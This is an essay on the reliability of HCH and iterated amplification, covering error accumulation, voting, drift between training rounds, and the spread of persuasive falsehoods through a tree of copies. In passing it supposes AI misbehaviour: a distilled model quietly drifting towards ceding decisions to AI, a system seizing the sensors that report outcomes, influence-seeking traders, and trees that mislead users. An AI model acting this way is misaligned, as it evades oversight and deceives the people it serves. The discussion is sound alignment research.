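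In self-rewarding training, a model grades its own answers and learns from the grades. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) reduces the long-run behavior to a bound on one number, κ, which each round replaces with M₀ + K√κ for constants M₀ and K. This map has a single positive fixed point, and κ approaches it geometrically from any start. At the fixed point, √κ is larger than K, so the slope K/(2√κ) is less than one half, and the remaining distance eventually shrinks by more than half per round. But κ is a coverage parameter, and coverage usually means how much probability a model gives to the answers that training should reinforce. A model with good coverage can still reinforce the wrong answers if it grades badly.

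*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a more encouraging theorem. In its setup, a model solves a problem step by step. At each step it proposes several ways to continue, a critic filters out unsound ones, and repeated comparisons select among the rest. If a comparison picks the better option with probability ½ + σ, the error from r comparisons falls as exp(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.1, about 115 comparisons bring this factor down to 10%, and with σ = 0.05 it takes about 460. A solution with L steps succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the total error at each step is at most δ/L, even if the steps aren't independent.

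Unlike the majority model, this result covers reasoning that moves from one question to another. It requires that the model sometimes propose a sound step and that its comparisons do better than chance. The second condition is the requirement that q be above one half, applied to a single step instead of the whole question. This is much easier to meet, because someone who can't judge a proof at a glance may still be able to judge its next line.

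*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that a related protocol for AI debate, called prover-estimator debate, keeps recursive debate sound under certain conditions stated in terms of computational complexity.

### Where people reason badly

H might start on the wrong side of some real questions. The researcher Wei Dai raised this concern in a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher within four years. He asked how anyone who relies on HCH thinks about the general unreliability of human reasoning, and gave decision theory as an example.

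Dai had Newcomb's problem in mind. You can take a closed box alone, or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can no longer change what is in the closed box. But people who take only the closed box usually leave much richer than those who take both. Most professional decision theorists seem to favor taking both, which Dai considers a mistake by the people who have studied the subject most.

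If Dai is right, a tree of copies of a typical decision theorist would probably return the wrong answer, with more agreement than the theorist started with. More time might not help, since the field has argued about the problem for decades. Many decision theorists would reply that Dai is wrong. That doesn't weaken his point much, because one of the two camps is wrong about a question that both have thought about carefully, and neither has a test that the other accepts.

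Dai also saw overconfidence in almost everyone on almost every topic, including morality and the nature of morality. He asked Christiano to imagine how future historians would explain that HCH "was a good approximation target for AI" despite all this. He also argued that AI companies should bear the burden of proof. In practice, critics have to produce convincing objections before a company will change its plans, but Dai thought the company should have much stronger theoretical foundations before it begins.

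The replies in the exchange lowered what the scheme has to achieve. Christiano said the approach of Jan Leike, who was then leading this work at OpenAI, didn't depend on HCH being good. Leike favored recursive reward modeling, in which people train AI systems to help them evaluate other AI systems. Its safety case rests on what Christiano called "offense-defense between teams of weak agents and strong agents". Leike understood this as the question of whether a smart system could sneak harmful code past a motivated human supervisor helped by a similarly smart system.

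That requires less than sound judgment about everything. In the terms of the model, the supervisor and the assistant have to do better than chance at finding the flaw in a piece of code, but they can be hopeless at decision theory. Leike saw no good reason to have ever believed that amplification or debate would scale indefinitely, and Christiano thought it unlikely without major conceptual progress. Both expected the methods to be useful for some time before the limits became a practical problem.

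Whether the defense wins is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models a chain in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. More and smaller steps help when the contest favors the overseer, but Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best when it favors the system trying to escape oversight.

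This does not resolve Dai's original examples. A supervisor who finds every flaw in a program may still rely on an AI system's advice about ethics or decision theory without being able to tell whether the advice is good.

### Questions of value

For some questions, there may be no true answer apart from what H would conclude. Many philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of that person would value, and HCH seems to make this idea precise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was drawn to this view about value, has described its difficulties.

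The order of reflection may change where it ends. Someone who reads a novel, has an experience and then hears an argument might arrive at different values than if the same three things had come in reverse. Ordinary life works this way. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, starts reading Seneca and falls in with libertarians. The effects of such accidents might disappear once a person has seen everything, but nothing guarantees it.

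His example of an egoist novel is harder to dismiss. Suppose a book contains no false statements or errors of logic, yet it regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on them too. Before reading the book they regard it as brainwashing, but afterwards they would regard it as insightful. If there is no independent truth about values, nothing outside these two points of view could settle which is right.

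In the majority model, the two attractors would then be two sets of values, each of which H endorses after arriving there, rather than truth and error. Carlsmith considers the proposal that the right way to idealize someone is the way their idealized self would choose, and objects that "Self-ratification is too cheap." A process that turned a person into a paperclip maximizer could easily leave them approving of that process. Such a self-approving result is a fixed point in the same sense as HCH, but that doesn't give it authority.

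Carlsmith also considers a process very close to HCH, in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and take only the steps that another ten copies would endorse after a thousand years of their own. He sees no reason to stop there. A hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten had missed, and someone would then have to check the hundred. HCH partly answers this because its tree has no upper limit on checking. But even an unlimited tree needs a particular H at every node, recorded on a particular day. Carlsmith imagines a man named Bob whose choice of procedure for settling his values depends on the weather or on what he had for breakfast. In HCH every copy of Bob has had the same breakfast, so consulting more copies doesn't average out its influence.

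Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful. Idealized versions of a person might disagree about a great deal but all agree that spending one's life eating bricks would be a mistake, and the person could reasonably defer to them on that. A commenter on his essay suggested going in small steps, each endorsed at the step before, and starting with the most obvious problems, such as the risk of extinction or destructive conflict. The commenter accepted that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, because people have conflicting desires and any process of reflection can shift the balance between them. Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable version of the idea. He thinks some of the choices along the way create a person's values rather than discover them, and that no procedure can make those choices for the person.

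### Fixed points and learning

Christiano's HCH is an amplified version of one person at one moment. Abram Demski compares it with logical induction, which describes a reasoner whose beliefs improve over time and includes theorems about that improvement.

The method runs a market in mathematical statements. Simple programs act as traders and bet on whether statements are true, and the prices at the end of each day serve as probabilities. A separate process keeps proving theorems, which settles some of the bets. The only requirement on the prices is that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

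*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that this condition implies several others. For instance, if the market gives a probability of about 80% to infinitely many statements in a suitable sequence, then 80% of those statements are true in the long run, provided the frequency converges. The market's probabilities also come to match statistical frequencies when there is no better basis for prediction. If no efficient method can predict a sequence of enormously distant digits of π, for example, the market comes to give a probability of 10% to each statement that one of these digits is a 7, long before anyone could compute the digit.

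The self-trust theorem matters most for the comparison. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a plain version, in which a reasoner that learns it will later assign a statement a probability above p assigns it a probability of about p or more now. This is stronger than expecting no change in one's probability on average. A reasoner could put a statement at 50% and be certain that its later self will compute the truth and then firmly believe the opposite. It would expect no change on average, but it would have no trust in its later self, and the theorem rules this out.

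The precise theorem lets the reasoner know its later probabilities only approximately. If the reasoner knew them exactly, the theorem would fail for a statement such as "my later probability for this statement will be below p", because a reasoner that knew its later probability was above p would know the statement was false. Logical induction gives such statements probabilities that approach p, much as the contrary H ends up with a coin flip.

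HCH has no comparable theorem. If H could consult HCH and then consult the result, the answers would be the same as before, so HCH has no later, wiser stage to trust. Demski describes HCH as a freeze-frame of deliberation. However large the tree grows, it corresponds to a single moment in a logical inductor's run. He thinks this matters because people don't automatically know the best strategy for dividing up a question. They could get better at it with practice, but the copies in HCH never find out which of their strategies worked.

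Bounded oracle induction, the variant that Demski uses, adds this kind of learning. Each trader is a strategy for answering questions and may consult the market. Feedback on past questions shifts weight towards the strategies that did well. Each day the market is already at a fixed point of consulting itself, as HCH is, and the theory describes how to improve from there. Demski would like a version of iterated amplification that approximates this process, but he doesn't know how to define one that starts from an actual person.

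The need for feedback also limits the comparison. One theorem in *Logical Induction* guarantees unbiased predictions along a sequence of questions if the answers to earlier ones become available before the reasoner has to predict the next. In mathematics, proofs can provide those answers. Nobody can look up the answer to Newcomb's problem, so this kind of learning would help little with the cases that worry Dai. Even in mathematics, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* concedes that the bounds on how soon they take hold are poor.

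In a comment on Demski's account, Christiano contrasted deliberation with trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it optimizes whatever the feedback rewards, which may not be what anyone wants. He also expected that traders with their own goals would come to dominate the market. They could predict well for as long as that gave them influence, then misuse that influence, though the long-run guarantees would limit how many times they could do so. The drawback of deliberation, Christiano wrote, is that "who knows if it works," but it allows the original person's preferences to guide the process, and a capable enough person may be able to control such internal competition.

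Demski replied that the line between the two is hard to draw, because deliberation itself involves a kind of trial and error, in which people weigh several hypotheses and shift their confidence towards those that predict better. He agreed that the logical induction algorithm, which runs a huge number of programs without first identifying which of them it needs, would be an unhelpful design for a real system. But he wanted to keep the condition on the prices as a standard for revising beliefs rationally. He added that, in the setting of logical induction, one can prove a version of Christiano's own hope that a strong enough deliberator can suppress the competition inside it.

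Christiano described a practical form of the same choice in the 2023 exchange with Dai and Leike. People can judge an AI system's proposed actions before it takes them, or they can let it act and judge the results. If they judge the proposals, they lose the benefit of anything the system knows about the consequences but they don't. If they judge the results, the system has a reason to seize control of the sensors that report them. Christiano was more interested in judging proposals, although he expected a realistic system to mix the two approaches and thought neither problem was severe at the time.

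## How mistakes build up in the tree and between training rounds

In Christiano's example, a tree with ten levels and ten consultations per copy holds about 1.1 billion copies. Suppose each copy performs one step and has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it wrong, an error rate far lower than most people's. About 1,100 steps will then fail, and the chance that none fails is about 1 in 10⁴⁸².

If three copies attempt each step independently and the majority answer is used, a step fails only when at least two attempts fail. That happens about three times in a trillion, so the expected number of failures in the whole tree drops to about 0.003.

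The amount of extra work depends on whether the three attempts share replies. If they share one set of ten, the tree needs three times as much work. If each attempt makes ten consultations of its own, and three copies attempt each of those, the tree grows to about 20 trillion copies. Sharing takes much less work, but all three attempts then have to ask the same questions, and any wrong reply reaches all three.

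Many mistakes do no harm, because the copy that receives a wrong reply notices the problem or doesn't need the reply. Let s be the chance that one wrong reply makes a copy's own answer wrong. With ten replies per copy, each level multiplies the error rate by about 10s and then adds the copy's own mistakes. If s is below 0.1, the error rate levels off however deep the tree is. With s = 0.05, it stays at about two in a million. If s is above 0.1, the error rate grows with every level. Over ten levels, without voting, the answer at the top is wrong about 0.1% of the time if s is 0.2, about 3% if s is 0.3, and nearly 90% if s is 0.5. This threshold resembles the earlier test for a unique solution, except that it includes only the consultations the answer depends on.

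### Mistakes that copies share

Voting removes only the mistakes that copies make independently, and copies of one person share the same misunderstandings. If H misunderstands how to compare money now with money later, three copies will all get the cost of the transit line wrong in the same way and vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

Even a small proportion of shared mistakes makes voting much less effective. If 1% of the one-in-a-million mistakes are shared, about 11 steps in the tree fail despite the voting, and larger juries don't reduce that number. Shared mistakes would cause as many failures as independent ones even if they made up only about three in every million mistakes.

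Using different AI models as voters may help less than hoped. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, surveyed eight models from six companies on 119 positions about human nature, knowledge and the world. The models agreed on about half of them. Agreement doesn't mean the models are wrong, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that models that share training data and methods are not independent draws. Copies of a single model have even more in common. Rewording a question or dividing it up differently might expose some mistakes that asking the same question three times would not.

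### Reliability amplification

In October 2016 Christiano described a version of the problem in which agents may be hostile as well as make mistakes. If a system combines ten agents, each with a 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad agent is enough to spoil the result, the system behaves badly almost 10% of the time. Repeating the construction soon makes failure almost certain. Christiano wanted a procedure that would reverse this loss of reliability, which he called reliability amplification.

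In his proposal, three agents drawn at random discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent has a small chance ε of being hostile, the probability that at least two are hostile is about 3ε², much smaller than the roughly 3ε probability that only one is. With one hostile agent, picking among the three proposals at random would go wrong a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to about ε. The procedure therefore helps only if honest agents can recognize one another, or one another's good proposals, more often than chance.

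This is harder than for ordinary computers, which can run a calculation three times and compare the results. Deliberation may have many acceptable results. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with agents that choose among them at random. If an agent that has chosen one good answer can't tell that the others are good too, comparing answers won't reveal the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Plans with several stages are harder still. Three agents may have three different plans, and if the group takes the first step of one plan, the other agents may not know how to continue when the agent who made it fails. They would have to work out a shared plan that any of them could carry on.

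The agents' abilities also have to be roughly equal. If the hostile agent is much cleverer than the other two, they may reject its proposal and still end up with a bad one, because it can cast the deciding vote for one of their own proposals that has a flaw they can't see.

Arguing and voting also take time away from the question itself, so Christiano expected a trade-off. Suppose combining more agents adds Δ′ to the system's capability but multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a vote costs Δ in capability and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating the two improves both capability and reliability if they can satisfy

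Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if combining agents multiplies failures by ten and a vote halves them, it takes about 3.3 votes to cancel the increase. Each combination then has to add more than 3.3 times the capability lost in each vote. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet this condition.

The calculation assumes that hostility occurs at random, regardless of the question. A reader of the proposal pointed out that if the agents are very likely to fail on a particular question, voting makes failure even more likely, as in the majority model. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem, security amplification.

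### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when every step has one right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution alone almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

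Meyerson and colleagues instead made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The prompt contained the position of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new position, both of which went into the next prompt.

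For each move, the system kept drawing answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, then the answer that first leads by k votes is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The model made roughly one error per thousand moves, so without voting it would have made about a thousand over the whole task. By this formula, requiring a lead of two votes would leave about one error on average, and a lead of three about 0.001. The actual run had no errors.

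This reliability took fairly little extra computation. The system made at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total, and the lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Dividing the task finely matters a great deal, however, because long sequences of moves rarely match from one attempt to the next. By the paper's cost formula, a model with a 1% error rate that had to produce 1,000 moves per call would make the whole task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

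The errors were not fully independent even in this uniform task. The error rate rose to about one in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), often because the model had started reasoning in circles. If errors were independent, the first two votes on a move should both have been wrong only once or twice in the whole task, but this happened much more often when Meyerson and colleagues counted long and badly formatted answers as votes. The final system discarded such answers, which reduced the problem.

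One move still took 18 rounds of voting. The published samples for that move include two wrong answers that both came from confusing which end of a list was the top of a stack. The model chose the same illegal move both times but wrote the resulting position differently, so the two answers counted as separate candidates and split the vote. The right answer won, and further samples confirmed its lead, but a mistake the model always wrote the same way would have been harder to outvote.

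The experiment is good evidence that voting can control small, mostly random errors over a very long task. It gives much less support to HCH, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the division into steps and the strategy. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and at this scale they tested only whether agents could carry out a plan. In a preliminary experiment, their agents also proposed ways to split up multiplication problems and voted on them. With enough votes, this system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

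Mistakes can also arise when a question is divided up. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, asked models to break questions into smaller ones and to show which answers depend on which. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 78% of the dependencies in the reference solution on questions that needed two steps, but only 34% on questions that needed four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 92% to 81%. In HCH, if a copy near the top leaves out a necessary question, it can get a wrong answer even if every copy below it makes no mistakes, and voting on the work of those lower copies wouldn't help.

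### Errors from distillation

In iterated amplification, each distilled model reproduces its training answers imperfectly, and H then relies on that model to write the next round's answers. In a comment under Christiano's post, Rafael Harth describes HCHᴾ as the limit of an endless series of such training rounds. That limit is useful only if the errors stay small as training proceeds.

Another model with invented numbers shows when mistakes build up between training rounds. H makes ten consultations in each attempt, and one wrong reply spoils the attempt. Distillation then adds its own error of either 0.1% or 0.05%. In the columns with voting, the training answer is the majority of three independent attempts.

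| Training round | No voting, 0.1% added | Voting, 0.1% added | Voting, 0.05% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 67% | 0.17% | 0.06% |
| 10 | about 100% | 0.28% | 0.06% |
| 15 | about 100% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 17 | about 100% | 84% | 0.06% |

With voting and an added error of 0.05%, the model's total error settles at about 0.06%, where amplification removes as much error as distillation adds. This balance is possible only if the added error is below a threshold of just under 0.09%. With an added error of 0.1%, the error rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.28% in the first ten rounds, so a developer might not notice the problem for a long time, but seven rounds later most answers are wrong.

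The balance also fails if a single bad round pushes the error rate above about 0.29%, even if distillation adds only 0.05%. Voting then can't stop the rate from rising further. Below that point, it shrinks back. In general, amplification can repair a small disturbance if an extra error in the model causes less than one extra error in the answers H writes with its help.

Making the attempts independent is even harder here than in a tree of people, because all three call the same network. If the network has learned a wrong answer to some question, it will probably return that answer in every attempt that includes the question. Voting won't help much unless the attempts reach the result in different ways.

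However, H continues to answer questions in every round, which limits how errors build up. On questions that H can answer alone, each round trains the model on H's own answers, so the only error is what the latest distillation adds. Questions one level harder depend only on those, and so on upwards. Errors on well-founded questions therefore build up with the depth of the question, not the number of rounds. The rounds in the table matter only because each one lets the model attempt questions one level deeper. H's answers don't limit errors in this way on questions that always lead to further consultations.

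Training by reward instead of imitation also offers some protection. If H scores actions from 0 to 1 and gives an arbitrary score 1% of the time, the average score of any action changes by at most 0.01, so a terrible action still scores badly. Christiano saw this as a built-in form of reliability amplification, but a learning algorithm that optimizes the score imperfectly will still make some bad decisions.

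### A change in what the model aims at

H can catch a wrong fact by asking for the evidence or by comparing two replies. A change in what the model aims at is harder to catch. Suppose a distilled model has come to favor plans that leave more decisions to AI systems. It could still answer factual questions as well as before. If few practice questions involve choosing between plans that differ in this way, its answers would match H's almost perfectly, so the measured distillation error would be almost zero.

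Amplification might then fail to correct the change, because the repairs in the table depend on disagreement between attempts. Every call to the model would have the same leaning, including H's calls to check a plan. If H accepted the recommendation, it would become a training answer for the next model. Nothing in later rounds would counteract the leaning unless H noticed the pattern without the model's help.

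Christiano has argued that some aims might instead correct themselves. A model that wants people to be able to correct it has a reason to report its own flaws and to help build a successor at least as easy to correct. Willingness to accept correction would then be an attractor, but a model far enough from it has no such reason to help. Some designs therefore add adversarial training, a deliberate search for situations in which the model would behave unacceptably, because agreement on ordinary questions can't rule out such situations.

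### Drift in systems that read their own output

Several experiments have measured drift in simpler systems, where a language model repeatedly processes its own output without retraining. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used six models to pass 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, the model had to rephrase the previous text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

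A straight line was fitted to predict the property at the end of a chain from its starting value. If the line's slope s is between −1 and 1, applying it repeatedly leads to a fixed point, and 1 − s measures how strongly the chain pulls texts towards that point. With s = 0.2, for example, two texts that start ten points apart end two points apart after 50 steps. Every combination of model, task and property had such a fixed point. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, whereas positivity changed little when the task was only to rephrase.

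The pull was stronger for more open-ended tasks. It was strongest for continuing a text, weaker for taking inspiration from it, and weakest for rephrasing it. This is mildly encouraging for HCH because narrow subquestions leave little room for drift, though open-ended ones such as "How should I approach this?" leave a lot.

Results after a single step also predicted the results of a whole chain poorly. In the task of taking inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. A developer who checks HCHᴾ by comparing one answer with what one person would write could miss a bias that shows up only many levels higher.

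Unlike HCH, the chains have no question to answer correctly, and each model sees only one text, so it can't compare several replies or return to the original. The chains also don't retrain the model, whereas iterated amplification does. Perez and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and others, who found that models trained on the output of earlier models sometimes lose the rarer kinds of output altogether. H's fresh answers are meant to prevent this, but they can only do so for the kinds of questions that H still answers.

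Conversations between two instances of the same model can drift much further. For its May 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two instances with an instruction such as "You have complete freedom" and analyzed 200 conversations of 30 turns. The conversations nearly always turned to consciousness and then to profuse thanks, and most ended in spiritual language, emoji or near-silence. One contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to do this.

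Even in automated tests where Claude had a specific role or assignment, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. But when the two instances could end their conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns, before it became spiritual.

One proposed explanation is that each instance's reply slightly strengthens the tendencies in the other's last message. A tendency that grows by 5% with every message is about 19 times as strong after 60 messages. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to games of Chinese whispers with AI image generators, which tend to end in grotesque caricatures.

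Later tests found different end states in different models. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the most common topic was still consciousness for Claude Opus 4 (about 35% of conversations), but it was performativity for Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. *Section 7* of those notes reports that Mythos Preview's conversations centered most often on uncertainty, and that 55% ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation. If long discussion were leading these models towards a truth about some subject, we would expect different versions to agree more. The differences suggest that the end state depends mostly on a model's training.

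In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for similar effects in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Debates between instances of one model started out alike and then moved towards a style typical of that model, even when neither side had a position to defend. The evidence that these end states are distinct is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own messages, and count any score above 1 as separation. But two models with identical sets of final messages would score 2, and half the models score below 2.

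When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew other models towards its own style, including its tendency to comment on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily. Ko and Geiping measured style and stance, not accuracy, so a model's influence on its partners was not evidence that it was right.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran 60-message conversations between instances of the same model and found the spiritual end state in four of seven models, which came from four different companies. In the other three, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the conversations mostly did not reach it. When the researchers put a finished conversation in front of new questions, models were more likely to endorse moral relativism and less likely to endorse mechanistic explanations of the world. They also gave safe responses to more of the harmful requests in a standard test,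 although a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on one model.

Free conversation is very different from weak HCH, but strong HCH is closer to it because copies can have long exchanges. If H were such a model, a long exchange about one part of a problem could change its answers about another part, even if the exchange included no argument or evidence relevant to those answers.

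## How persuasive falsehoods and manipulation could spread through the tree

A wrong cost estimate moves up the tree because the copy above asked for it. Other messages could move up because the copies who read them feel they must pass them on, even if the messages answer a question nobody asked.

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that HCH would favor messages of this kind. He imagined a copy deep in the tree that drops its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, followed by an argument. If the argument convinces the copy that reads it, that copy sends it further up, and the next may do the same. How far it gets depends on how persuasive it is, whether or not X is true. When two such messages reach the same reader, the reader has to choose between them and usually picks the more compelling one. The message that arrives at the top may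 therefore be the most persuasive of an enormous number, even though every copy meant well and none of them was looking for it. (cousin_it's "universal answer" was a text that already had this power. Wentworth's argument describes how a tree could come across one.)

Some invented numbers show how strong the selection could be. A tree with ten levels and ten consultations per copy has a billion copies at the bottom. Suppose one in a thousand of them writes a stray message, and 100 of those million messages are gripping. A reader passes on a gripping message 80% of the time and an ordinary one 5% of the time. Nine readers, including the copy at the top, have to pass a message on before it becomes the final answer. If the messages don't interfere with one another, the expected number that survive is about 13 for gripping messages and 0.000002 for ordinary ones. Selection has then turned a 10,000-to-one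 majority of ordinary messages into a majority of gripping ones of about seven million to one.

As with ordinary mistakes, if readers pass on a type of message more than one time in ten, it becomes more likely to reach the top as the tree gets deeper. But a larger tree also produces a wider variety of messages, so it is more likely to contain one that readers pass on that often.

Selection can also favor true messages if careful readers find them more convincing. Suppose readers pass on a true message 90% of the time and an equally gripping false one 80% of the time. After nine readers, the ratio of true to false messages has grown by a factor of about 2.9, but false messages will still outnumber true ones if they started out much more common. In Fukushima's groups of language models, true messages had no such advantage.

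Wentworth called his case a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He said copies would write such messages a "nontrivial fraction of the time" but gave no more precise estimate.

### Shared goals and free labor

Wei Dai, though skeptical of HCH himself, thought Wentworth relied too much on intuitions about human institutions. In HCH, all the workers share the same values, and any number of them can help with coordination.

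Dai's point about values came from economics, where theories of why markets waste resources and why large firms exist depend on people having different interests. If economists assumed that everyone had the same interests, most of these inefficiencies would disappear from their theories. They couldn't explain why monopolies are harmful, and would find it hard to explain why people don't all work as independent contractors.

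Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. He thought a major obstacle was credit assignment, or working out which people and decisions were responsible for a result. This takes information as well as good intentions. People can learn from a price, for example, how costly something is to others, which they may not know even if they care.

Another participant supported this with an example from the pandemic. The members of a shared house spent hours every week negotiating rules about what each of them could do, until they switched to a tax of one dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Each member calculated their own tax and paid it to the house. The tax saved a great deal of negotiation, even though the members trusted each other to be honest.

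Dai accepted that prices help even among people who agree. But selfish people also have a reason to distort prices and claim undeserved credit, a problem HCH would not have. Working out costs in detail is slow and laborious for a household, but an infinite tree has free labor for it. Dai asked why "alignment + infinite free labor" would still not be enough.

In reply, Wentworth described startups of about 20 people where he had worked. He thought their members were basically aligned and weren't trying to game the credit, but they still had many coordination problems. Even without selfish goals, people also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, avoid tests that might prove them wrong, and blame other people's work when something fails. Copies of H would have the same habits, and selection would favor them, because an answer without its counterarguments is more persuasive and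 spreads further.

Shared goals therefore remove deliberate distortion but not selection. The startup cases don't show how much free labor would help, since the startups had none. In the example with invented numbers, extra checking would be enough if it cut the rate at which readers pass on gripping messages from 80% to less than 10%. One participant suggested that a tree could devote 90% or even 99% of its work to incentives, monitoring and training in careful reasoning. Wentworth answered that HCH would have to do all of this itself, and that it looked about as hard as the alignment problem.

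Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful about HCH. He agreed that this kind of selection could be a major problem, but he didn't think there was good real-world evidence that it would by itself make teams of agents useless.

### When a copy has something better to say

A person can even have good intentions as a reason to send a stray message. *Epistemology of HCH* sets out Joe Collman's question-ignoring argument about AI debate, which assumes that the human judge cares about consequences and wants to do what is best for the world.

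This judge is instructed to pick the better answer to the question under debate, but wants to know which decision would be best for the world, and will act on that instead if enough is at stake. Collman argues that the stakes are always high in a debate between very capable AI systems, because they could provide extremely valuable information at any time. The most valuable information will usually be unrelated to the question, such as a cure for a cancer in a debate about a bus timetable.

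Collman argues that the judge has a reason to reward the debater who reveals the cure, even though the judge would still have the cure after voting for the other side's correct answer about buses. The vote is also a training signal, so rewarding the cure will lead future debaters to offer more information of that kind, and those future answers matter far more than this one.

In iterated amplification, H's answers become training data, so the same reasoning about training applies to an altruistic H. In a pure HCH tree, an altruistic copy has less reason to ignore the question. It starts with the same memories as the copy at the top, so it has nothing urgent to report unless it discovers something during its own session. It can also work out that its copies will reason as it does, and that a tree in which everyone ignores the question is useless. An altruist therefore has good reason to stick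 to the question in most cases. But a copy that believes it has made a rare and vital discovery will feel entitled to make an exception, even if it has only been misled by a gripping argument.

Shah's picture of H avoids some of this. He imagines an AI system with roughly human competence that is only trying to do its task, rather than a complete simulated person with all the other desires people have. Whether training can produce such a system is a separate problem, which Shah considers the hard part.

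### Experiments and alert readers

One participant in the discussion with Wentworth thought HCH was vulnerable to this kind of selection mainly because it rarely tests its conclusions against the world. He asked whether people in a science lab, who could run experiments on many of their subquestions, would do better.

Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments. Without experiments, he expected sensible copies to be pessimistic about their chances and to spend a huge part of their effort making sure their beliefs still matched reality. He didn't think this was hopeless, because what people already know about the world contains far more evidence than any single experiment. An experiment can stop a false message that makes a prediction someone can check in the time available. Experiments help less with claims about ethics or about what will happen in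 fifty years.

The risk also depends on who H is. Wentworth pictured a tree of copies of himself and guessed that most of them would politely refuse to take part. If they cooperated in something more like a society, with small teams and open forums, he didn't expect selection for persuasive messages to cripple them, because "that's exactly the sort of thing they'd be on the lookout for".

He wasn't confident about this. Most people probably believe that an organization made up of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and Wentworth thinks most of them are wrong, so he was suspicious of his own belief too. He was much more pessimistic about trees made up of copies of most other people. The participant who had asked about experiments pointed out that H could be a small team of people who distrust different kinds of argument, with different teams at different levels.

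In the numerical example, alert readers pass on fewer messages. Warning readers about urgent appeals would help a lot against crude ones, but less against messages that look like normal, well-argued answers, so selection among alert readers would favor those messages.

### Computations with ends of their own

Christiano has a related worry about processes rather than single messages. Since a tree of copies can run any program, it can run one that makes plans. Each copy might perform a small, harmless-looking step of a computation whose goal none of the copies shares.

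Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, describes two ways this could happen. In one, the group selects among patterns of behavior that spread through it, and a pattern that pursues its own goal spreads well. Shah argues that the size of the tree matters because selection among 10¹⁰⁰ people would be much stronger than the evolutionary selection that produced humans, who have plenty of goals of their own.

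Manipulation can also arise without selection. One copy asks what the user wants and gets back an approximate description of the user's values. It then asks which action is best according to those values. Both questions seem sensible, but together they make the tree optimize for a description that may be wrong, and an action that scores well on it may involve misleading the user. Christiano thinks that to avoid this, H would need to be more than sensible and understand which kinds of optimization are dangerous. He called this an important theoretical problem.

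To deal with goal-directed computations, Christiano proposed using HCH to check HCH. A filter receives the full record of questions and answers that led to a result. Copies of the human give the best argument that something in the record is a problem, then decide whether, given that argument, the result should be rejected. Their work is filtered in the same way. The check runs three times, and if the majority verdict is to reject, the user gets a special symbol instead of an answer.

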